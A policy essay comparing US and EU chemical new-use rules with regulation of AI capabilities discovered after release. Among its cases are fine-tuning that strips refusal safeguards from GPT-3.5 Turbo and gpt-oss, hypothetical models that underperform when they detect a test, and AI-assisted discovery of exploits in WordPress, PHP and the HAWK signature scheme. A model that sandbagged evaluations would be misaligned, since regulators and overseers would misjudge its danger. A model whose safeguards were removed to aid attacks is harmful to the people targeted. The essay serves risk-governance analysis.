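# Regulating AI capabilities discovered after release: what chemical new-use rules offer

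## Why a check at market entry is not enough

Market entry is when a company may lawfully sell a chemical or offer an AI model, whether or not a regulator has formally approved it. Much product-safety law focuses on that moment, but some dangers are discovered only later. Chemical regulators have used tools for handling these dangers for about fifty years: advance notice of new uses, duties to report hazards, re-evaluation, restriction and withdrawal. Regulators of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, now face a similar problem with much less experience.

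The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* traces the case of PFAS, or "forever chemicals", back to about 1961, when toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up decades later, PFAS had spread through raincoats, food packaging, water supplies and human blood.

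In August 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model already on the market, by training it further on their own data. Two months later, the computer scientist Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that training the model on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke down the safeguards that had made it refuse dangerous requests.

### Three situations that call for different rules

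The PFAS case went wrong because people learned something new about products they were already using, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo case because customers could change the product itself. An unchanged product can also be put to a use that nobody had begun when the regulator last looked at it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats the revival of an abandoned use as a new use. In April 2019 it barred companies from resuming discontinued uses of asbestos without its review, according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary of the law for the US Congress (Yen and Bowers, 2021).

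These situations need separate rules because people learn of the danger at different times. A company knows when it is planning a new use, so a regulator can require it to give notice and wait. Nobody can give advance notice of a discovery, so the law can only require whoever makes it to report it, and the regulator to reassess the danger.

It is easier to tell whether a changed chemical is still the product that entered the market than to tell whether a changed AI model is. TSCA, the main US law on industrial chemicals, applies to substances with a "particular molecular identity", so a company that alters the molecule has a new chemical and must go through the market-entry check again. A fine-tuned model has different parameters from its parent but may or may not behave almost identically, and there is no accepted test for whether it is still the same model.

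The three can also occur together. A firm might fine-tune a model, use it for a new purpose and discover in the process that the model can break into computer networks.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Risk depends on both the harm something can cause (the hazard) and who comes into contact with it, how much and for how long (the exposure). A solvent that damages the liver is equally hazardous in a sealed reactor and in a household spray, but the spray puts far more people at risk. For an AI model, the hazard is a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and exposure depends on who can reach the model, with which tools and behind which safeguards. When a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download (making it an open-weight model), exposure rises sharply but the hazard stays the same. Fine-tuning the model can increase the hazard.

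US agencies took much of this vocabulary from a 1983 National Research Council report, which regulators call the Red Book. The forever-chemicals essay describes its four stages. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause a given harm (hazard identification), how the harm grows with the dose (dose-response) and how much of the substance people encounter (exposure assessment). They then combine the answers (risk characterization).

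Assessors have had especially stubborn disputes over dose-response, because they must extrapolate from heavily dosed animals to lightly exposed people. Under a linear no-threshold model, the extra risk is R = βd for any dose d, however small, where β is the slope. Under a threshold model, the extra risk is zero until d passes a level d₀. The choice of model can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. AI evaluators have not yet agreed on a unit of dose.

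The Red Book also separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The essay says this separation has broken down in AI. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of test determined the answer in advance. This matters because AI law, as of late 2026, leaves most of the testing to developers.

### What chemical law requires before sale

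Congress passed TSCA in 1976 and amended it heavily in 2016. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it first manufactures a new chemical commercially. The agency then has 90 days, which it may extend by up to 90 more, to determine whether the chemical needs regulation. Yen and Bowers, describing the law as of July 2021, show that the agency must do much of the work. The company submits the information it has. If the EPA needs more, it can require tests, but it has to justify the demand, and before it restricts anything it must find that the chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". Until 2016, the agency could choose whether to review a notice.

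Existing chemicals got onto the EPA's inventory more easily than new ones. About 60,000 were listed soon after 1976 because companies reported that they were already making or processing them. More than 26,000 new chemicals have been added since. The EPA has restricted only a few of the older group. It tried to restrict many uses of asbestos in 1989, but two years later a federal appeals court struck down parts of the rule because the agency had to weigh the costs of its action. In response, the 2016 amendments required the EPA to work through existing chemicals in order of priority and to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though it still considers them when choosing a remedy. Companies must also notify the EPA before putting an existing chemical to a use that the agency has listed as significant and new.

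In the European Union, REACH (the regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) puts more of the burden on industry. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that wants to make or import a substance in quantity must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply standard information about its risks. Dodds, in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), stresses that companies registering the same substance share their test results and split the costs, partly to spare animals from repeated testing. REACH also narrowed the gap between old and new chemicals by requiring companies to register substances that were already on the EU market, with deadlines that ran until 2018. Registration is not approval, and authorities can still restrict a registered substance later.

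Pesticides come under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), not TSCA. Of these laws, FIFRA is the closest to a licensing system. The EPA must register each product before anyone may sell it, and the applicant must show with test data that the product will not cause unreasonable harm when used as the label directs. Because the registration covers the uses on the label, a new use needs a new decision. Older products were also a problem under FIFRA. In 1988 Congress ordered the EPA to re-examine pesticides first registered before November 1984, because many of those registrations rested on data that fell short of newer standards.

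The intended use of a chemical often determines which US law applies. For example, the EPA has examined bisphenol A under TSCA as an ingredient of plastics and resins, but TSCA does not cover the same chemical when it is used as a food-contact material. A general-purpose AI model has no short list of intended uses, so it is much harder to decide at market entry what the developer should show.

### What AI law requires at release

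The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that provide general-purpose models. All of them must document certain information for authorities or for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also address dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

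These providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, but they do not have to wait for permission to release it. Most have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can use to show they comply.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The EU's strongest instruments therefore work after release. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act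 obligations*, the Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to keep its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The Act has a stricter entry check for AI systems in high-risk applications, an assessment of whether they conform to standards. EU legislators have postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU safety law covers.

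Three US states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. All three laws cover "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents to the state within fixed deadlines.

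SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves much to the developer's judgment. The developer defines the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. It carries out the assessments, or hires someone to, and publishes summaries that may omit trade secrets and security matters. It also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. However, the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

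New York comes closest to requiring a licence, at least on paper. Under the amended text on the New York State Senate website, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the items the statute lists for this statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, none of which concerns what the model can do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. State officials had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

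From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish their frameworks and hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. A developer does not have to pass an audit before it releases a model.

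Release in the EU and in these states therefore depends on self-assessment and disclosure, and developers face penalties if they fail to do either properly. This leaves a gap for dangers discovered after release. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If researchers find a dangerous capability in an unchanged model that has been on the market for a year, the developer does not have to produce a new report, although it must still review its general framework annually.

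### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Several public figures and organisations have proposed strengthening the check at market entry by creating an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what such a regime needs to work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes the firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This changes firms' behaviour well before any decision. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and they try to keep the regulator's goodwill because they will soon need approval for the next product.

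Medicines are well suited to a check at market entry. The regulator assesses a particular molecule, made by one of a fairly small number of known firms, and can see when a trial is taking place. Above all, most of what can go wrong is familiar. Specialists have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can estimate how often it will occur and how badly it will harm patients.

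Frontier AI meets almost none of these conditions. People all along the distribution chain can fine-tune a model or add scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan or use tools, and either can change the risk. This makes it unclear what counts as a new product and how far evidence about one version applies to another. With a drug, thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can pool their data. The difficulty of applying evidence across versions is as much a problem for any system of hazard reports after release as it is for approval.

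The firms that deploy a model often lack the expertise and the access to proprietary information needed to test it rigorously. A model can also be dangerous before it reaches the market, because a thief can copy its parameters and run them, whereas a failed drug is harmless on the shelf.

Testing before release can also miss harms. Regulators cannot reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms that people fear from AI, and they may not have thought of some of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may behave better in tests than in use.

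Carpenter and Ezell rank the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions as the greatest obstacles. Enforcement has since become somewhat easier, at least in the EU, where the AI Office can now obtain access to models, but the lack of indicators looks harder to fix.

Even medicines can need further study after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies, or 31 percent. An AI regulator that let models onto the market in exchange for promises of later testing should expect a similar result unless it can do more than send developers reminders.

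Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval of AI may not exist yet, but they would keep the FDA's example as a long-term possibility. In the meantime, they would learn from lighter measures such as registration, reporting and better methods of evaluation. The FDA's history gives some support to starting with lighter measures. In 1906 federal officials received powers to inspect drugs on the market and remove them. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after a series of crises and advances in pharmacology, and proof of effectiveness was required only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this approach has a weak point, which is that a regulator cannot count on learning from a catastrophe that is hard to recover from. Tools for use after release are therefore better suited to harms that build up or have warning signs than to a single disastrous misuse.

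### Earlier comparisons with chemical law

Other writers have compared AI with hazardous substances. Dodds, in what he calls a thought experiment, borrowed mainly from chemical rules on market entry. He suggested that companies register AI systems for well-defined applications such as facial recognition, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs as chemical companies do under REACH. This approach would suit a product with one main purpose better than a general-purpose model.

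The forever-chemicals essay draws instead on the history of risk assessment to warn that companies will try to control how people measure harm, and that small harms can accumulate unseen. It also concedes that the analogy is imperfect because the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and minor changes can alter how safe they are. Restricting a system that produces text and images also raises questions of free expression that do not arise for an industrial solvent.

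Neither piece discusses the US rules on significant new uses, so a comparison of them with AI has to start from the rules themselves.

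## How AI capabilities come to light after release

Whether the rules for chemicals could help with AI depends on how people learn that a released model is more dangerous than its tests showed. Sometimes the testers missed some of what the model could do. In other cases, someone later connects the model to better tools, lets it work longer, or fine-tunes it to add a skill or weaken its safeguards. Users also find abilities that nobody had looked for.

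These routes often overlap, which makes them hard to anticipate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for foreseeing misuse as immature, particularly for frontier models, whose abilities depend on their context, instructions and tools. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

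### Weak elicitation

A model's score on a capability test depends on the tester's effort as well as the model. Unclear instructions, a short time limit or a missing tool can lower the score, so it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the best result anyone could get from the model. Nobody can measure this gap directly on the day of release, because the best result may come from a method nobody has tried yet.

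*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most advanced model, to improve on published attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The first runs produced nothing. The model wrote that there was nothing easy to find, citing how much AES had already been studied. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After that message, a suggestion to try a harder target, and three more short prompts, the model produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

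The attack works only on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even then it is far from practical. But its discovery shows how testing can miss a capability. None of the prompts contributed an idea about cryptography, yet a tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not do this kind of research.

Standard tests seldom involve so much persistence. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported cybersecurity tests run with extended thinking switched off and effort at its default setting, though the model had a tool that let it reason between steps. Under these settings, the model still solved all 35 challenges it attempted from Cybench, a public benchmark, in every one of ten trials. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at least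 as high as the hardest question requires, so Anthropic had started to rely more on tests against real software.

Time also limits evaluations. Outside evaluators gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. They attributed its failure to find the fifth partly to poor research judgement and partly to too little time for experiments. Anthropic described the results as a lower bound.

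### Test recognition and uneven effort

A model's output can change if its input contains signs of a test or if the subject of the task looks dangerous, whereas a solvent is equally toxic whether or not anyone is testing it. An evaluator may therefore mistake a model's underperformance for a lack of ability.

In the first AES runs, Mythos Preview gave up because it judged the problem impossible. A model that detected a test could stop short for another reason, such as training that had made it cautious about tasks that look like hacking. In either case the score would be too low, and the evaluator could not tell why from the score alone.

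Even moderate underperformance in testing could put a model below a regulator's danger threshold. Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the law treats 25 percent as dangerous. If the model completes a third fewer tasks because it detects that it is being tested, it scores only 20 percent.

Evaluators can check whether a model's effort depends on how a task is described by presenting the same task in different ways, for instance as a safety test and as a routine software job. A large difference between the scores would suggest that it does.

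### Tools, scaffolding and the compute-equivalent gain

Even when testers draw out a model's best performance, the score applies only to the tools they used. *Atlas*, from the Google-owned security company Wiz, describes an agent built around existing models that searches software for security flaws and checks each finding from start to finish. Wiz says the agent found more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in code that people had examined for decades. That total does not show how much of the result came from the models and how much from the software around them.

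Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to measure such contributions. Ten extra points on one test may represent far more progress than ten on another, so to make improvements comparable, they convert each one into the amount of training computation that would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain.

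To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, such as a web browser, researchers measure a model's performance on a test with and without it. They then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would have needed to match the enhanced model's performance. The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

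For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a fairly small language model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and some other tools. It then outperformed GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train. Matching Toolformer without the tools would therefore take more than 20 times the original training computation, so the gain is greater than 20. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed a different model trained with about seven times its computation, which shows only that the gain was more than 7. The gain from the same tools therefore varies by task.

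The figures below come from published experiments that Davidson and colleagues collected. The one-time cost is a share of the computation used to train the original model, and the running cost is a multiple of the cost of using that model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
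| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding (a system called LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

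Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. GPT-4 took an estimated $50 million of computation to train, so 1 percent would be $500,000. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator that watches only the largest developers will miss many of the people able to fine-tune one.

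The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any individual figure. The method also assumes that the comparison models made the best use of their training computation. If a large model was trained inefficiently, the ratio overstates the gain from beating it. A gain of 20 on a mathematics test is also not equivalent to 20 times more training in general, because extra training tends to improve performance on everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

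Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the dangerous one. The gain from enhancements could help to set the buffer's size. For example, if known enhancements are equivalent to a twentyfold increase in training, a developer might protect a model as soon as one with 20 times its training would be dangerous. But Davidson and colleagues did not know how well enhancements combine, or whether the gains would hold for larger models.

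Developers have since built several of these enhancements into their products. OpenAI, for instance, now trains its models to reason before they answer, so users may gain little by asking for step-by-step reasoning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to improve the hacking ability of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, by training it on successful solutions, letting it choose among several possible next steps and giving it repeated attempts. Only very large numbers of attempts added more than four percentage points. On biology questions, taking the most popular answer from several copies of the model did not help.

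These results are in percentage points, so they do not translate directly into compute-equivalent gains, but they suggest that the 2023 figures are too high for the same techniques today. They are weaker evidence about newer techniques, because Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolding, and they point to earlier studies in which more elaborate systems that divide work among several agents did better.

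### More computing at the time of use

A user can also get more out of an unchanged model by paying for more attempts or longer reasoning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who tries ten times has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries a thousand times has a better than 99 percent chance.

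Success rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, and an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked.

Making repeated attempts is less useful when failures have serious consequences. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

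OpenAI has started to report performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, as in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models. Such a curve is more informative, but it still ends at the highest level of effort that the developer tested.

#### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic then used Mythos Preview to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

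The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. They mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

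A developer could hardly test every possible ability this thoroughly before release. A hundred problems at the same budget would cost $10 million, and somebody would still need to think of the right hundred problems. Checking the answers can also take a lot of work. The HAWK result was easy to check because the researchers could run the attack, but two of them needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES result was correct.

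Mythos Preview had only partly entered the market. Anthropic had restricted it to vetted partners since April 2026 because of its cyber abilities, and a cryptographer's blog post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), still called it unreleased on 29 July. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so the discovery came within about three months of the launch.

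The launch documents had warned that the model could find and exploit software flaws, including some in cryptographic libraries. The cryptographic flaws were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound methods, whereas the HAWK attack exposed a weakness in the mathematics of the method itself. Readers of the launch documents would have known that the model was dangerous in this general area, but not that it could find a weakness of this kind. It is also unclear how long such an ability remains exclusive to one restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

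### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model new skills or make it more likely to use skills it already has. These two effects are easy to confuse in test results, and the most detailed public experiment on the subject shows why the distinction matters.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They then trained that version separately in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles.

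They compared the results with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that outsiders could not download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

The biology training raised scores substantially, though part of the increase came from the loss of refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model scored above the estimated expert level of 20 percent. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

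The cybersecurity training helped very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues noticed that most failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Further training on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

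OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this fine-tuning, and OpenAI released the model. Such fine-tuning is a much better test of an open-weight model than checking how often the released version refuses. However, the training data was limited, and the comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models. They also warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

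The cybersecurity result is probably out of date as a guide to newer models. It shows that in 2025 fine-tuning could not make up for a model's weak general skills. Frontier models are now far better at long tasks, and OpenAI expects specialised training to help them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to find unknown flaws, develop exploits and refuse fewer risky requests. OpenAI limits it to authorised security work, but a downstream modifier with an open-weight model of similar ability would face no such limit in practice.

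#### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can try to make fine-tuning less dangerous by removing hazardous material from the original training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by filtering out harmful content on biological and other weapons. It also cut several broader biology datasets by about half.

To check what the second step had achieved, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training had included the fuller biology data. They first gave o4-mini the same treatment to stop it refusing. The two models performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had made little difference. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

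This does not settle whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer has removed completely. The comparison tested a reduction in general biology material, and the team did not put the most hazardous documents back. They list doing so as one way an attacker might do better than they did, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Until someone runs that experiment on a model, its developer should not treat filtering as proof that the ability is permanently gone.

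### Discovery by users

Before release, developers test a model for a few weeks or months with a limited number of people. After release, many more people try it on problems they know well. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two examples of this appeared within a month.

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the US government's request, Mascellino (2026) reported at the end of June in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated the model's cyber ability as High, which is below the top level, Critical. It reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not autonomously carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. When announcing the preview, OpenAI had said that this conclusion rested partly on tests with the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and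 had cautioned that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

A low average score on a security benchmark is not very reassuring if the few successes are the dangerous ones. Irregular, an outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model scored only 19 out of 197 on one set of challenges, but also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems.

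#### WordPress

On 20 July, eleven days after the system card appeared, the security researcher Adam Kues published *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Kues 2026). He had spent $25 using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a remote code execution (RCE) flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Such a flaw lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, and this one worked against a standard installation without a password.

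Kues used a model available on paid plans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. He adapted instructions that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and let up to four agents work on the WordPress source code. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the model turned an initial flaw into a complete attack in just over ten hours.

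This may be consistent with the system card, since Kues chose the target and the goal, and WordPress may be less well defended than a modern browser. But few readers of the card would have expected a customer to produce a complete attack on such widely used software for $25.

#### PHP

The flaws in PHP, the programming language used by as many as 70 percent of websites, came to light in a similar way. The security firm Calif found the first of them during an OpenAI-funded audit. According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), the work began on 30 July and led to the discovery on 1 August, about three weeks after the GPT-5.6 system card. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the firm says it used only generally available models and no special tooling. Google's Wiz independently found the flaws some weeks later, using its Atlas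 system, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already done extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. But it had an unusually good idea of where to look. One of its contacts, Stefan Esser, had discovered a related weakness in 2004. A user reported a seemingly harmless bug of the same kind in 2020, and auditors came across it again in 2024, but nobody showed that an attacker could exploit it, so it remained in place. Calif asked the model questions based on Esser's earlier work. The firm thinks knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

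The PHP case is therefore a good example of an elicitation gap, which a specialist closed by asking the right question. OpenAI had already disclosed in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities. No developer employs specialists in the history of every important piece of software, so customers are likely to make more discoveries of this kind.

Some of those customers will not report what they find. The second, independent discovery by Wiz shows that once a model can find a flaw, other people may soon find it too. In this case, several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released its fixes on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

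### New use, new knowledge or changed product

When testing misses a capability because of weak elicitation or misleading test behaviour, or when users discover one, the product is usually the same and only knowledge of it has changed. The same is true when someone discovers that a model can do more with a larger computing budget, although falling prices can then expose many more people to the danger. Kues did not alter GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic attributes the HAWK attack to the same Mythos Preview it launched in April. A rule that applied only when someone modified a model would have missed both cases. It can also be hard to tell whether a hosted model has changed, since providers can run different versions under one name, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

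Fine-tuning changes the product. It increases the hazard if it adds a skill, but only the exposure if it just weakens safeguards. The fine-tuning of GPT-5.6-Cyber did both, and OpenAI tries to offset the added risk by controlling who can use the model.

Tools and scaffolding are harder to classify. Wiz can build an agent such as Atlas around a model without changing the model's parameters. Atlas could count as a new product under a law that covers complete AI systems, but it would be the same product under a law that covers only models.

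The clearest case of a new use is Anthropic's decision to try Mythos Preview on cryptographic research. The company chose the task before knowing whether the model would succeed, so it could have notified a regulator in advance. Kues also knew what he was about to attempt. But users of a general-purpose model start unfamiliar tasks all the time, and almost all of these tasks are harmless. A notice rule for AI would have to define the uses it covers narrowly enough for people to recognise them before they begin.

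## Advance notice before a significant new use

Under section 5 of TSCA, the EPA can list new uses of a chemical in a significant new use rule (SNUR). Before starting a listed use, a company must send the agency a significant new use notice (SNUN) and wait for its decision.

The EPA can list a use in a SNUR without showing that the use is dangerous, and listing a use does not ban it. This makes a SNUR easier to issue than a restriction on something companies already do. But a SNUR works only if the use has not begun, and it failed badly in a case where the use had been under way for decades.

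### From proposed rule to decision

The EPA first decides which uses to list. Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires it to consider all relevant factors, including these four:

- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of people's or the environment's exposure
- how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
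- how companies can be expected to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

All four concern quantities, handling and exposure. The EPA also considers toxicity, but a new use can be significant even if the chemical is no more toxic than before. Moving a solvent from sealed reactors into household sprays could be enough.

The agency then publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. The publication date is normally the cut-off, and the EPA cannot list a use that was already ongoing that day. When it proposed changes to a group of SNURs in October 2025, EPA (2025) called it "incumbent" on any company with an ongoing use to report it during the comment period. A company that begins a listed use after the cut-off has to stop when the final rule takes effect, file a notice and wait. Otherwise, companies could escape a rule by starting the use before the rule became final.

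Once the rule is final, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes, imports or processes the chemical for a listed use. It must submit the information it has about the chemical's effects and describe anything else it can reasonably find out. It usually does not have to run new tests first, although the EPA warns that a notice without test data is more likely to lead to restrictions. The EPA can extend its review by up to 90 days for good reason.

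The EPA must end its review with one of five determinations. The same five apply to notices for new chemicals, according to the agency's *TSCA Section 5 Premanufacture Review of New Chemical Substances*. The EPA must not consider costs when it judges the risk.

| What the EPA determines | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The use presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA prohibits or limits it, by an order or by a proposed rule that takes effect immediately |
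| There is too little information for a reasoned evaluation | The EPA issues an order that prohibits or limits the use as far as necessary |
| Without enough information, the use may present an unreasonable risk | The same kind of order |
| Companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and substantial release or exposure is likely or possible | The same kind of order |
| The use is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start at once, even before the 90 days are over |

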